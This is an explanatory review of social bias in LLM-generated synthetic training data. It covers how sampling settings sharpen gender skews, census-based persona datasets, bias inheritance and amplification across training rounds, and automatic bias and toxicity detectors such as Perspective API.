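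Later researchers found similar gaps with other methods, including one adapted from a psychological test of word associations. Researchers give the model a list of words and tell it to write a name, such as Julia or Ben, next to each. Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Do LLMs Have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?*, summarise a study that tested eight tuned models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for such associations. The study found widespread stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, such as a link between race and criminality. Because the method forces a choice, it shows which name the model links more strongly with a word, but not how often the stereotype would appear in ordinary writing.

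Lin and Li (2025) reviewed this research in *Implicit Bias in LLMs* and concluded that developers' safeguards have made explicit bias almost imperceptible, while implicit bias persists. "Implicit" refers to unconscious attitudes in people, but in a language model it means only that the bias appears in choices and associations rather than in direct statements. Although many of these studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, the StereoTales audit found much the same gap in 2026, when models with excellent scores on direct tests still wrote stereotyped stories.

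Tuning might also strengthen weak associations. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* examines how easily cues in a prompt sway a model's answers. Base models almost never followed the cues, but their internal activity contained a faint trace of the bias, which tuning made three to five times stronger. The study did not test social stereotypes, so it shows only that tuning can strengthen a weak bias of this kind.

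### Filling in what the prompt leaves open

A request for a short biography of a nurse does not specify the nurse's gender, but the text usually will. The model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. An early name or pronoun can determine the gender for the rest of the text, because once "Maria" appears, for example, "she" becomes almost certain.

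Resnik defines bias in general as the degree to which a system follows its prior disposition instead of the information it is given. By that definition, a model has a lot of room for bias when it fills in details the prompt doesn't specify, because it has little information to base them on.

The person running the generator can change the probabilities with a setting called temperature. The model first gives each possible token *v* a score *z*(*v*). At temperature *τ*, the probability of the token is

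P(*v*) = exp(*z*(*v*)/*τ*) / Σ exp(*z*(*w*)/*τ*),

where the sum runs over all possible tokens *w*. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. At any other temperature, the effect is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/*τ* and then rescaling so that the total is 1.

Suppose the next word must be "she" or "he", with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. At a temperature of 0.5, the power is 2. Squaring gives 0.49 and 0.09, and dividing each by their sum, 0.58, gives about 0.84 for "she" and 0.16 for "he". The table shows what this would mean for the 500 nurses in the earlier example if this one choice settled each nurse's gender.

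| Temperature | "She" | "He" | Expected number of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 350 |
| 0.7 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 385 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 422 |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 493 |

The effect of lowering the temperature builds up over several details. Suppose a biography involves three independent choices, each with a 0.7 probability for the likelier option. At a temperature of 1, 34% of the texts will contain all three likelier options, compared with 60% at a temperature of 0.5. The typical character becomes much more common, even though the model's underlying probabilities have not changed.

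Another common setting, top-p sampling, removes unlikely options. With a top-p of 0.9, the software keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. If the next word is a pronoun for a nurse, and "she" has a probability of 0.92 and "he" has 0.08, the software keeps only "she" and the nurse is always written as a woman.

The evidence from real models is mixed. In the OLMo 3 study, raising the temperature by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of a female character by 0.71, which amounts to a fall of roughly 60% over the full range tested, from 0.2 to 1.0. The arithmetic predicts such a fall for a model that leans towards women. Thaler and colleagues, however, found that sampling settings and prompt types together explained less than 3% of the variation in women's share. They tested a narrower range of temperatures, 0.7 and 1.0, and looked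 for a general shift towards one gender. Sharpening makes female-leaning jobs more female and male-leaning jobs more male, so the two effects can partly cancel out in such an analysis.

A strong leaning can dominate a dataset even when the temperature isn't low. If a model gives "she" a probability of 0.99 when it writes about a nurse, about 99% of the nurses will be women at a temperature of 1. Van der Linden and colleagues collected occupational profiles in which some models typically gave everyone in a job the same gender, which suggests that leanings this strong are common.

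### What the dataset builder can control

The simplest choice is which generator to use, but switching generators changes the bias without removing it. When Amidei and colleagues gave models only personality questionnaires, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, like GPT-3.5, produced mostly women, while Llama 3.1-70B produced mostly men.

Raising the temperature helps only up to a point. Even at a temperature of 2, the probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 in the example would become about 0.60 and 0.40. The setting also applies to every word, so a temperature high enough to balance the pronouns would cause more grammatical and factual errors.

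A more precise method is to have a program make some of the choices, such as length, style or a character's gender, and insert them into the prompt. Yu and colleagues tested such attributed prompts in 2023, in *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*. According to Prabhune and colleagues, Yu's team found that datasets ChatGPT wrote from simple prompts had significant biases, including a regional one, and that varying the attributes improved the models trained on the data.

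If a program chose the gender of each of 500 nurses by coin toss, about half would be men. But this method controls only the attributes someone included. If the prompt includes nothing about family or ambition, the model could still write that the women have children and the men get promoted.

Choosing each attribute separately can produce implausible combinations, because attributes are correlated in real people. Meyer and Corneil give the example of a three-year-old surgeon who has been married for 30 years. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Personas therefore start with a statistical model, built from census tables and other official data, that draws age, sex, education, marital status, occupation and place of residence together. A separate step draws scores for five personality traits.

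A language model starts writing only after it receives this profile. It first adds a cultural background, skills, career goals and hobbies, then turns the results into nine descriptions of matters such as the person's finances, health and taste in food. NVIDIA's *Nemotron Personas (en_US)* (2025), the documentation for an extended version of the American dataset, names GPT-OSS-120B as the model that wrote the text.

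### What census data can and cannot fix

A dataset builder can use census data to control who appears. According to NVIDIA, the ages in its American dataset follow the uneven distribution of the real population, whereas a language model on its own typically produces a bell curve. A model's own choices can be narrow, as in the characters that Amidei and colleagues collected, most of whom were around 30.

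A synthetic dataset can match the real totals for each attribute and still get the combinations wrong. Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, compared NVIDIA's dataset of one million Korean personas with official figures. The totals for age and sex matched almost perfectly, but the link between sex and occupation was only 58% to 73% as strong as in the official figures, depending on how Bae sorted the job titles. Women made up about 29% of machine operators in the dataset, compared with 10% in Korea, and 41% of office workers, compared with 53%.

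The likely cause is the sampling, which happens before the language model writes anything. According to NVIDIA's documentation for the Korean dataset, sex, income, education and field of study influence occupation independently, with no interactions. The dataset also misrepresents other combinations, such as age, sex and military service. Military service is compulsory for Korean men, and Bae estimates that more than a quarter of those aged 19 to 22 are on active duty at any time. In the dataset, only 1.1% of men aged 19 to 25 were.

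Bae found a similar flattening in the American personas. Women made up about half of the construction labourers, 46.5 percentage points above the real share of roughly 4%. This is puzzling, because NVIDIA's documentation for the extended American version suggests that occupation depends on sex. The errors varied between countries, and in the French dataset none of the six occupational groups was far enough from the official figures for Bae to flag it.

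Bae treats these gaps as inaccuracies and does not judge whether they are unfair. Someone using the personas to simulate a survey of Korean workers would get misleading results.

Even if the sampling were perfect, the language model would still write the descriptions. The American dataset has no field for race or ethnicity. Instead, the model writes about each person's cultural background from a profile that includes their name and home town, so its associations with a surname can enter the text. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) reports that when models were prompted to describe themselves as Black people, they favoured words like "resilience" and "strength". For non-White groups in general, they emphasised "heritage" and "culture".

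NVIDIA instructs the model to avoid stereotypes while acknowledging cultural influences. In StereoTales, a similar instruction removed only a small part of the stereotyped associations, so NVIDIA's is unlikely to be enough. NVIDIA also uses the personas in simulated conversations, where one model plays the user. A model writing such a conversation has to invent more details about the person and may add more stereotypes.

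### Is harmful bias inherent in language models?

Resnik, a linguist at the University of Maryland, argues that no amount of adjustment will solve the problem of bias as long as developers build language models the way they do now. Pretraining teaches a model to predict human writing as accurately as possible, which requires it to capture much of what leads people to write as they do, including their prejudices.

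Resnik illustrates the argument with three statements about nurses that are statistically true in the United States: a nurse works in healthcare, is likely to wear blue clothing at work, and is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. Working in healthcare is part of what the word "nurse" means, while the other two statements just happen to be true. Using blue clothing to guess who is a nurse does no harm, but it would be wrong to assume that a woman in a dress at a party is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit. All three are patterns in text, and nothing in pretraining marks the dress pattern as one that a model should not use.

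Resnik argues that later tuning cannot fully remove a model's biases. Tuning on human feedback normally includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, because without it the model can produce gibberish that still earns high rewards. The penalty preserves harmful associations along with useful knowledge. Resnik compares the process to squeezing a balloon, where pressure in one place makes it bulge in another.

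Some of the OLMo results fit that comparison well. Preference tuning left the first OLMo as far from an even gender split as its pretraining text, but in the opposite direction. In OLMo 3, tuning made women appear more often but kept the occupational stereotypes.

Other results show that design choices matter more than the balloon comparison suggests. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the first OLMo's average distance from an even split (from 0.35 to 0.21) and almost eliminated the gap in computing jobs. *From n-gram to Attention* found that architecture and the age of the training text affect bias. If prediction alone determined the outcome, models trained on broadly similar text should not differ as much as the ones Amidei and colleagues tested. These results show that developers can change how strongly a model's underlying associations appear in its output, but not that the model has lost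 them.

Resnik acknowledges that his argument is not a proof, and that a model might learn to separate the three kinds of statement. He also found few systematic studies of harm caused by biased models outside the laboratory. His conclusion applies to general-purpose models trained on huge, largely unselected collections of human writing, not to every possible language model. He accepts that it could change if developers chose the text more carefully or built in a distinction between what a word means and what usually accompanies it.

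The builder of a synthetic dataset can also work around an association without removing it from the model. A generator that strongly links nursing with women will still write about a male nurse when the prompt asks for one. Resnik's argument applies more strongly to the details that no prompt specifies, which will be most of them in a dataset of any size.

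## Does a model trained on biased synthetic text become biased?

When a generator fills in details that its prompt leaves open, those details become training material for other models. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, use the term "bias inheritance" for when a model picks up bias from the synthetic text it is trained on. They found that training on synthetic text changed how models treated men, women and people from different cultures. But the changes did not always match the bias in the text, and in some models they went the opposite way.

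### Mixing synthetic and human text

The team varied the share of synthetic texts in the training set, which it calls the bias ratio:

γ = |*D*ₐ| / |*D*|,

where |*D*ₐ| is the number of synthetic texts and |*D*| is the number of all training texts. It tested ratios of 0, 5, 10, 20 and 50%. The name is a little misleading, because the ratio counts every synthetic text whether or not it contains anything biased.

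The training set for gender bias had 3,600 biographies, so a ratio of 5% meant 180 were synthetic. The human-written biographies came from Bias in Bios, a collection of biographies from the web. The team picked equal numbers of men and women in six professions: architect, dentist, nurse, painter, professor and software engineer. The main model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 2024, wrote the synthetic biographies, and the team trained the same model on the mixture.

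The prompts covered six types of bias. They either described one person (contextual) or had the model choose between two (contrastive). They involved one characteristic (single) or several (intersectional), and either stated the characteristics directly (explicit) or only hinted at them through a person's name (implicit). Because a name suggests both gender and culture, the implicit prompts were always intersectional. The team also used a neutral prompt for comparison.

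| Type | What the prompt for a biography contains |
|---|---|
| Neutral | A profession only |
| Contextual, single, explicit | A profession and a gender |
| Contextual, intersectional, explicit | An age, a gender and a culture |
| Contextual, implicit | A name, such as João |
| Contrastive, single, explicit | Two colleagues described by gender, with a request to write about the outstanding one |
| Contrastive, intersectional, explicit | The same, with age and culture added |
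| Contrastive, implicit | The same, with only the colleagues' names |

Each training example showed a biography and asked for the person's profession. The team tested the trained models on this task with biographies of 150 men and 150 women per profession. It also tested them on two tasks that the training examples did not cover. In the hiring test, the model chose by name alone among eight equally qualified candidates, one man and one woman from each of four cultures (Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish). In the salary test, it read a real biography and recommended an annual salary.

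### Accuracy, pay and hiring

Li and colleagues report that adding synthetic text, whatever its type or ratio, made the model better at naming men's professions and worse at naming women's. They suspect that the synthetic text strengthened a bias towards men that the model already had from pretraining.

These shifts were small. Average accuracy stayed between roughly 80% and 82% for men and between roughly 84% and 87% for women, and one percentage point is only nine of the 900 test biographies for each gender. The model was more accurate for women throughout, so the shifts narrowed the gap in accuracy. If fairness were measured by that gap, the biased text would appear to have made the model fairer.

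The salary results are easier to interpret. Recommended salaries rose for both genders but rose more for men, which widened the pay gap. Men's averages ranged from about $115,000 to $135,000 and women's from about $100,000 to $115,000. The widening was significant for every type except the contrastive implicit one.

After training, the model chose Arabic candidates less often in the hiring test and Spanish candidates more often, with a larger increase for Spanish men than for Spanish women. Of the six bias types, contrastive explicit and contextual implicit bias were the most harmful. But the neutral prompt, which mentions no group, produced the largest hiring disparities.

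In the neutral biographies, Llama wrote about more women than men in every profession except architect, including software engineering. A model trained on text that overrepresented women still raised men's salaries more than women's, so counting the men and women in the dataset would not have predicted the result.

### Survey answers and stories

To study cultural bias, the team used 2,833 examples based on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions with answers from people around the world. Llama generated the synthetic part by answering as someone from a particular culture or judging which of two people would agree more with a statement.

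Li and colleagues then tested the trained models on 16 public datasets. On tasks they considered directly related to bias, such as detecting homophobia or insults, scores fell even at low ratios and kept falling as the ratio rose. On indirectly related tasks, such as detecting spam or vulgar language, scores generally improved at ratios of 10% and 20%. They suggest that the extra text helped the model generalise.

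The improvement is only partly reassuring, because the distinction between tasks directly and indirectly related to bias is unclear. A Portuguese test of misogyny counts as directly related, while a Spanish one counts as indirectly related, as does a test of hate speech against immigrants and women. Scores also changed by no more than a few points in either direction.

The trained models also wrote stories about characters with names from each culture. The share of negative adjectives fell for Spanish characters at every ratio but rose noticeably for Arabic characters at 20% and 50%.

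### Models that shifted the other way

Four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters behaved much like Llama. After training on a half-synthetic mixture, they raised men's salaries more than women's and hired fewer women. The pay gap was generally wider in larger models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B did the reverse on both tasks.

In the largest of the experiments, GPT-4o-mini also shifted towards women. Li and colleagues took 89,600 human-written biographies, replaced half of them with synthetic ones, and trained the model on the result. It then recommended lower salaries for men and higher salaries for women, and chose fewer men to hire. It had already chosen women in roughly three-quarters of cases or more before this training, so its hiring moved further in the same direction. Li and colleagues suggest that earlier tuning for fairness had made the model favour women. That would be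 consistent with the tuned OLMo models that wrote about too many women.

Li and colleagues count shifts in either direction as bias inheritance, so almost any change in how a model treats two groups would qualify. Their results are good evidence that synthetic text can change how a model treats groups, but weaker evidence that the model takes on the particular bias in the text.

### Three mismatches and three remedies

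The paper blames three mismatches between synthetic and human text:

- **Values:** Llama's survey answers often differed from those of the people it was imitating, especially for Arabic and Chinese culture.
- **Groups:** The neutral biographies had unequal numbers of men and women.
- **Distributions:** The team compared the texts' embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents them. In most cases, the synthetic and human texts formed separate clusters.

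These comparisons show that the mismatches exist, but not how much of the damage each one causes. The team designed a remedy for each.

| Remedy | Method | Where it helped most | Where it was weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Put a warning that the text may contain bias before each synthetic text | Classifying biographies; salaries | Hiring, with a modest gain only at a ratio of 5% |
| Mask | Replace names and cultural labels with a placeholder, and "he" or "she" with "they" | Low ratios; explicit comparisons between people | Salaries and hiring, especially at high ratios |
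| Loss | Penalise differences between the average embeddings of synthetic and human text | Salaries in nearly all cases; hiring at ratios up to 20% | Some salary cases at 50% |

The loss remedy adds this term to the quantity that training minimises:

*L* = (E_human[φ] − E_synthetic[φ])²,

where φ is a text's embedding and E is the average over all texts of that kind. Matching averages has the same limitation as matching census totals: the combinations of traits, and so the stereotypes, can still differ.

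Masking gendered words was the weakest remedy for gender bias, so other features of the synthetic text probably matter too. None of the remedies worked consistently on the stories about characters from different cultures. For GPT-4o-mini, which had shifted against men, both the warning and the masking raised the salaries it recommended for men, but a gap between men and women remained. Li and colleagues conclude that remedies applied during training are not enough for subtle biases, and that developers also need to take more care in designing how the text is generated.

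### Text from ordinary prompts

Most prompts in these experiments specified a gender, a culture or a comparison between two people. A typical dataset builder would not do this systematically and would usually have far more than a few thousand texts. The neutral prompt is closer to normal practice, and its large effect on hiring suggests that a model can inherit bias even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. But this prompt asked only for biographies, so every synthetic text was about a person.

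An older study, *LLM See, LLM Do* (Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues, 2024), used broader prompts. The researchers generated text with Llama 2 7B and Mixtral 8x7B from the 52,000 general instructions in the Alpaca dataset. They then trained those two models and Llama 2 13B on each generator's output, for six combinations in total.

The prompts did not ask for any particular trait, but the trained models changed in many ways. They most clearly inherited the preferences of the model that had generated their training text. When choosing the better of two answers, they agreed with that model more often, by up to 13.2%.

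Social bias did not follow such a simple pattern. The table shows how training on text from Llama 2 7B affected Llama 2 13B. The first three rows are bias scores on the BBQ questions that give no evidence for either answer, and a score of 0 means no bias. The last row is the chance of a toxic reply to prompts chosen to provoke one.

| Measure | Before training | After training | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|
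| Bias about age | 29.13 | 21.96 | 20.27 |
| Bias about gender | 13.26 | 7.69 | 7.02 |
| Bias about disability | 7.71 | 13.88 | 5.66 |
| Toxic replies | 72.33% | 91.67% | 79.66% |

The trained model moved towards its generator on age and gender, which made it less biased. But it ended up worse on disability and toxicity than either model had been before training. Toxicity increased in five of the six combinations, and Mixtral's chance of a toxic reply rose from about 70% to 99% after it trained on text from Llama 2 7B.

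One possible explanation, which Shimabucoro and colleagues take from earlier research, is that models lose some of their safety tuning when they are trained on ordinary, useful examples. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) found in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* that fine-tuning on human-written data can also remove safeguards. So a model that behaves worse after training on synthetic text did not necessarily pick up that behavior from the text. Only a comparison with training on human text can separate the effect of synthetic text from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

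*Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (Zhang and Pavlick, 2025) compares the effects of synthetic and human training examples on a bias unrelated to social groups. Zhang and Pavlick trained Llama-2-7B to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Models often take the shortcut of answering yes if all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. The researchers expected ordinary synthetic examples to strengthen this shortcut, but that did not happen consistently. Human examples still usually helped more or did less harm.

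This may be because complete word overlap predicted the label "yes" almost equally well in Zhang and Pavlick's synthetic and human data. Pairs with complete overlap were about twice as common in the synthetic data, but "yes" was the right label for about 92% of them, compared with 90% in the human data. When Zhang and Pavlick instead selected synthetic examples that always fitted the shortcut, accuracy on the cases where it fails dropped towards zero.

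Ordinary synthetic text about people can resemble the second, deliberately biased dataset. For example, the single-gender occupational profiles that van der Linden and colleagues collected would give a model hardly any exceptions to the gender pattern to learn from. For a dataset of maths problems and tables, the weaker result from the ordinary examples is probably the better guide.

### Steering a model by selecting its training text

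If trained models pick up traits that nobody intended, developers can also try to pass on traits they want. Shimabucoro and colleagues call this active inheritance. For each prompt, they collected several answers, scored each one with a program and trained only on the answer with the highest score, or the lowest when the score measured something undesirable.

To reduce toxicity, the researchers used about 51,000 prompts, roughly a fifth of which were potentially harmful. Five models answered each prompt, and the researchers trained on the answer that Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer, rated least toxic. As a control, they also trained models on answers picked at random. The table shows the expected toxicity, from 0 to 100, of a model's most toxic answer in 25 attempts.

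| Trained model | Before | Random answers | Least toxic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 71.7 | 70.5 | 42.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 65.2 | 72.6 | 42.5 |

The comparison with random answers shows that selecting the answers had an effect beyond that of the additional training. Llama 2 7B's toxicity fell by 40%, while its average score on seven general tests hardly changed (from 59.97 to 59.71). Choosing among ten answers from a single model worked almost as well for Mixtral, but less well for Llama. Because Perspective API both selected the training answers and scored the results, the models may partly have learned to avoid what it penalises.

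This method needs a score for each answer, which is hard to define for many social biases. Shimabucoro and colleagues note that their bias measures depend on special test questions and so are harder to optimise directly than toxicity, which a program can score in any text. In the earlier nurse example, no single biography is more biased than another, so selecting the best one for each prompt would leave the skew in place. Selecting a balanced set might work, but would require comparing the biographies with one another.

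### Why repeated training might amplify bias

A trained model can generate the training text for the next one. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, bias then compounds with every round, because generated text over-represents what is common and leaves out what is rare.

The temperature setting shows how this could happen. In the earlier example, a temperature of 0.5 raised the probability of "she" from 0.7 to about 0.84. If the next model learns the new probability exactly and generates text at the same temperature, the probability rises again. Adding human text to every round slows the increase. In the last column of the table, half of each training set is human text in which 70% of nurses are women.

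| Model | Probability of "she", synthetic text only | Probability of "she", half human text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| After round 1 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| After round 2 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| After round 3 | 0.999 | 0.82 |

The probability levels off at about 0.83 when half the text is human-written and approaches 1 when none is. At a temperature of 1, it would stay near 0.7 in both cases, apart from random variation. Real models do not copy shares exactly, but the calculation shows that amplification depends on how developers generate and mix the text.

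### Five rounds of training on biographies

Li and colleagues ran five rounds of training, each on an equal mix of neutral synthetic text and human text. Recommended salaries rose for men and fell for women, widening the gap by a few thousand dollars. Arabic candidates became steadily less likely to be hired. Accuracy at naming professions declined for both genders, so men lost the small advantage they had gained from a single round.

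In August 2026, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, reported a similar experiment with a control. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model from 2024, and 27,752 human-written biographies spread evenly over 28 professions. The model had to choose between a person's real profession and a related one. For each profession *c*, the researchers subtracted the percentage of women it classified correctly from the percentage of men, giving a difference *g*(*c*), and then combined the differences:

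Gap = √(Σ *g*(*c*)² / 28).

They generated new biographies either by having the model continue the opening words of a real one or by showing it three real examples. After each round, they either continued training the latest model or went back to the starting model and trained it on the latest text.

| Source of the text | Model trained in each round | Gap at start | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
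|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real openings | Latest | 13.18 | 15.84 | 15.90 | 19.38 |
| Three examples | Latest | 13.18 | 16.36 | 15.64 | 13.45 |
| Real openings | Starting | 13.18 | 17.51 | 14.15 | 17.92 |
| Three examples | Starting | 13.18 | 16.39 | 18.15 | 18.90 |

When the model kept training on human biographies instead, the gap stayed between about 11 and 13, so repeated training alone is unlikely to have caused the increases.

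The gap grew in the first round in all four settings, while scores on a test of general knowledge fell by less than two points. This supports the paper's main claim that bias can grow before other damage becomes obvious. The evidence that bias compounds steadily is weaker. In the third setting, nearly all of the increase came in the first round. In the second, the gap returned almost to where it began, but apparently because the model was failing rather than becoming fairer, since its general knowledge score had by then fallen to 24.6%, about what guessing would achieve.

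The results for single professions show large but erratic changes. In the first setting, the difference for nurses grew from 9 to 43 points in favour of women. The alternative answer for a nurse was "physician", so the model increasingly mistook male nurses for physicians. In the third setting, the same difference rose from 8 points in round 3 to 49 in round 4, then fell to 12 in round 5.

### Traits that fade

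Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested other traits in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further.) They gave models one of seven artificial traits, such as superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, and trained each successive model on the previous one's output. The trait usually stayed the same or faded.

In one set of 270 runs where models learned from documents, only 12 amplified the trait by at least 15 points out of 100, the paper's threshold. Amplification was also sensitive to small changes. With 24 initial examples, one model grew more superstitious in every round, but with 26 the trait almost disappeared. When the trait was amplified, the text usually became less coherent, and in one case it became little more than strings of emojis.

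The exception was preference training, where several traits grew reliably as Roe and colleagues repeatedly trained a model to prefer its own recent answers to the original model's. The growth mostly disappeared when they restarted from the original model in each round. Proskurina and colleagues also recorded their highest gap, 20.37, in a continuously trained model, so restarting may limit amplification in both studies.

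Social stereotypes may still be more persistent than the artificial traits. In most of Roe and colleagues' experiments, every round began with a model that lacked the trait, so anything the text didn't pass on was lost. A model that already associates nurses with women has no such neutral starting point. The paper cites earlier research in which political bias grew over repeated training of GPT-2, a 2019 model. It also notes that beliefs can pass between models through data that never mention them, an effect called subliminal learning.

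All of these experiments fine-tuned existing models, mostly small ones, on a few dozen to tens of thousands of texts. Roe and colleagues describe their document experiments as many orders of magnitude smaller than pretraining. A dataset like FinePhrase, with more than a billion samples, can make up half of a new model's training data. A new model starts without any associations, so the text could influence it more than it influenced the fine-tuned models.

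## How is synthetic text screened automatically?

Nobody can read a billion samples, so dataset builders who want to remove biased or harmful text use automatic detectors. An invented sentence helps to show how the main kinds differ:

*Like most women, Elena has a gift for comforting people, which makes her a wonderful nurse.*

The sentence is friendly, but it credits Elena with a trait because she is a woman. Cignarella and colleagues distinguish stereotypes, which can pass as normal, acceptable language, from hate speech, which is often openly hostile.

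| Detector | Input | Output | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | A text | The listed words it contains | Find slurs, or mentions of a group |
| Toxicity classifier | A short text | A score for each type of abuse | Find rude or hostile comments |
| Stereotype classifier | A sentence | A label or a strength score | Find stated beliefs about groups |
| Regard classifier | A text about a person | A label such as "positive" or "negative" | Find unfavourable portrayals |
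| Guard model | A text and a written policy | A verdict and a policy category | Find violations of the policy |
| Judge model | A text and a question | An answer or a rating | Find whatever the question describes |
| Dataset-level count | All the texts | Shares of groups and their links with traits | Find skews across many texts |

All of these except the dataset-level count check one text at a time.

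### Word lists

The simplest detector compares each word in a text with a list of slurs and insults. Some lists also include a bias score for each word, according to Görge and colleagues. The sentence about Elena contains no insults, so this detector would find no match.

Other lists contain words for social groups. A program can use them to count mentions of women, for example, or to select sentences for another detector to check.

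Görge and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to help write lists of gendered words. For each gender, the model suggested 300 words in each of 15 runs. The team removed duplicates and words that never appeared in its text collection, and a person then checked the most frequent remaining words. The final list had 142 pairs of male and female words.

The team kept a word on the list only if it referred clearly to one group. They excluded personal names, which can be ambiguous, and words linked to a group only by stereotype. In the example, the list would match "women" and "her" but not "Elena" or "nurse". Counting "nurse" as a female word would build the stereotype into the measurements.

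### Toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier is a model trained on labelled comments to recognise abusive language. The best known is Perspective API, a free online service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. Google's *Get started with Perspective API* explains that users send a comment and a list of the attributes they want scored. The service returns a score between 0 and 1 for each attribute. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists attributes including toxicity, insult, threat and identity attack.

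Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. This definition suits newspaper comment sections, where many of the first users of Perspective applied it. It suits a synthetic biography less well, because a biography is not part of a discussion.

Perspective nevertheless became the standard tool for research on language models. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied it. Researchers used it to filter training data in 29 of them and to evaluate language models in 61.

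The service scores each text without any information about who wrote it or what came before. It also scores only the first 501 characters, which is less than half of a 200-word story. Jigsaw's documentation does not mention this limit.

The scores are also easy to misread. A score of 0.7 does not mean that a comment is 70% as bad as it could be, or that 70% of people would object to it. Jigsaw normalised the scores on a collection in which half the comments were toxic. Suppose that a text with a score of 0.7 has a 70% chance of being toxic in that collection, which means odds of about 2.3 to 1. In a dataset where only 1% of texts are toxic, the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1. The odds for the same text fall to about 2.3 to 99, a chance of roughly 2%. (This assumes that the toxic texts, and the harmless ones, are of similar kinds in both collections.)

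Users also have to choose a threshold. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers often used values such as 0.7 without a clear reason and sometimes without reporting them. Görge and colleagues, who used the identity attack score to look for stereotypes in short test sentences, chose 0.25 after trying to find the best threshold.

Jigsaw defines an identity attack as a negative or hateful comment that targets someone because of their identity. The sentence about Elena refers to her identity, but it is not negative or rude, so it does not meet the definition of an identity attack or of toxicity.

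Detoxify is the most popular open alternative to Perspective, according to Hartmann and colleagues. Its makers trained it on data from three public Jigsaw competitions, so its scores reflect much the same definition of toxicity. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18.

### The closure of Perspective API

Perspective API closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw explains in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen and that it will not help users move to another service. After that date, researchers will not be able to repeat a filtering step that relied on Perspective or check an old score.

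Repeating old results was already difficult because Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions. Hartmann and colleagues describe a study that used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a well-known collection of test prompts. The later version labelled 49% fewer prompts as toxic.

Hartmann and colleagues do not recommend a single replacement. They advise researchers to save Perspective's scores for existing datasets before the closure, along with the date, the threshold and any version information. They have also released scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets as a fixed reference for comparisons with older work.

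For new projects, they recommend models with downloadable weights and clear version numbers. Anyone who uses a judge model to detect toxicity should publish its prompt and settings. New evaluations should use human labels where possible, or calibrated open-weight classifiers. (A calibrated score of 0.7 would be right about 70% of the time.)

They are less keen on switching to another company's online service. OpenAI's moderation tool, for instance, is free and has 13 fixed categories, but OpenAI can change the model behind it, as Jigsaw did with its own tool. They conclude that no available classifier comes with both reliable version records and a clear description of what it measures and where it stops working. However, they wrote a position paper and did not test how well any of the alternatives would perform.

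### Classifiers for stereotypes and regard

A stereotype classifier addresses the problem in the sentence about Elena more directly. Developers can train one on sentences that people have labelled as stereotypes or not. But Görge and colleagues point out that researchers often invented the training sentences, which differ from ordinary text, and that the classifier may work only for the social groups in its training data.

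The two-step filter mentioned earlier uses prompted language models instead. It checks only sentences that contain a word from one of the group lists. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (2024) marks possible stereotypes. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (2024), a larger model, then identifies the grammatical form of the group's name, how broadly the sentence generalises and whether the description is positive or negative.

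A linear regression combines these features into a weighted sum that scores how strong the stereotype is. The team rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. It did not ask the larger model for an overall judgment, because the model's own biases could have influenced the answer.

In the sentence about Elena, the important features would be the plural "women", the qualifier "most" and the flattering description. "All women" would be a broader generalisation than "most women". The flattering tone would affect the strength score, because the team included tone to bring the scores closer to people's rankings of stereotypes.

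Regard classifiers measure how favourably a text presents a person or group. Regard differs from the general mood of a text. An obituary for a respected surgeon is sad, but it presents the surgeon favourably. A regard classifier would measure how the example presents Elena and women in general, and it presents both favourably.

A regard label is therefore more informative when a developer compares groups. One method described by Görge and colleagues covers ten attributes but searches for only one keyword per group. It identifies which meaning of an ambiguous keyword applies before classifying the regard. Its makers suggest balancing a dataset so that different groups receive similar proportions of favourable and unfavourable descriptions. Balancing these proportions would not reveal whether groups are praised for different things, such as women for kindness and men for skill.

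### Guard models and judge models

Toxicity classifiers have a fixed definition of harm. Guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, receive a written policy along with the text, so a developer can change the policy without retraining the model.

Llama Guard's standard category for hate covers statements that advocate discrimination, contain slurs or express hatred towards people because of sensitive personal characteristics. The sentence about Elena does none of these things. A dataset builder could add a rule against attributing traits to people because of their gender, which would cover the words "like most women". How well the model applies an unfamiliar rule would need to be tested.

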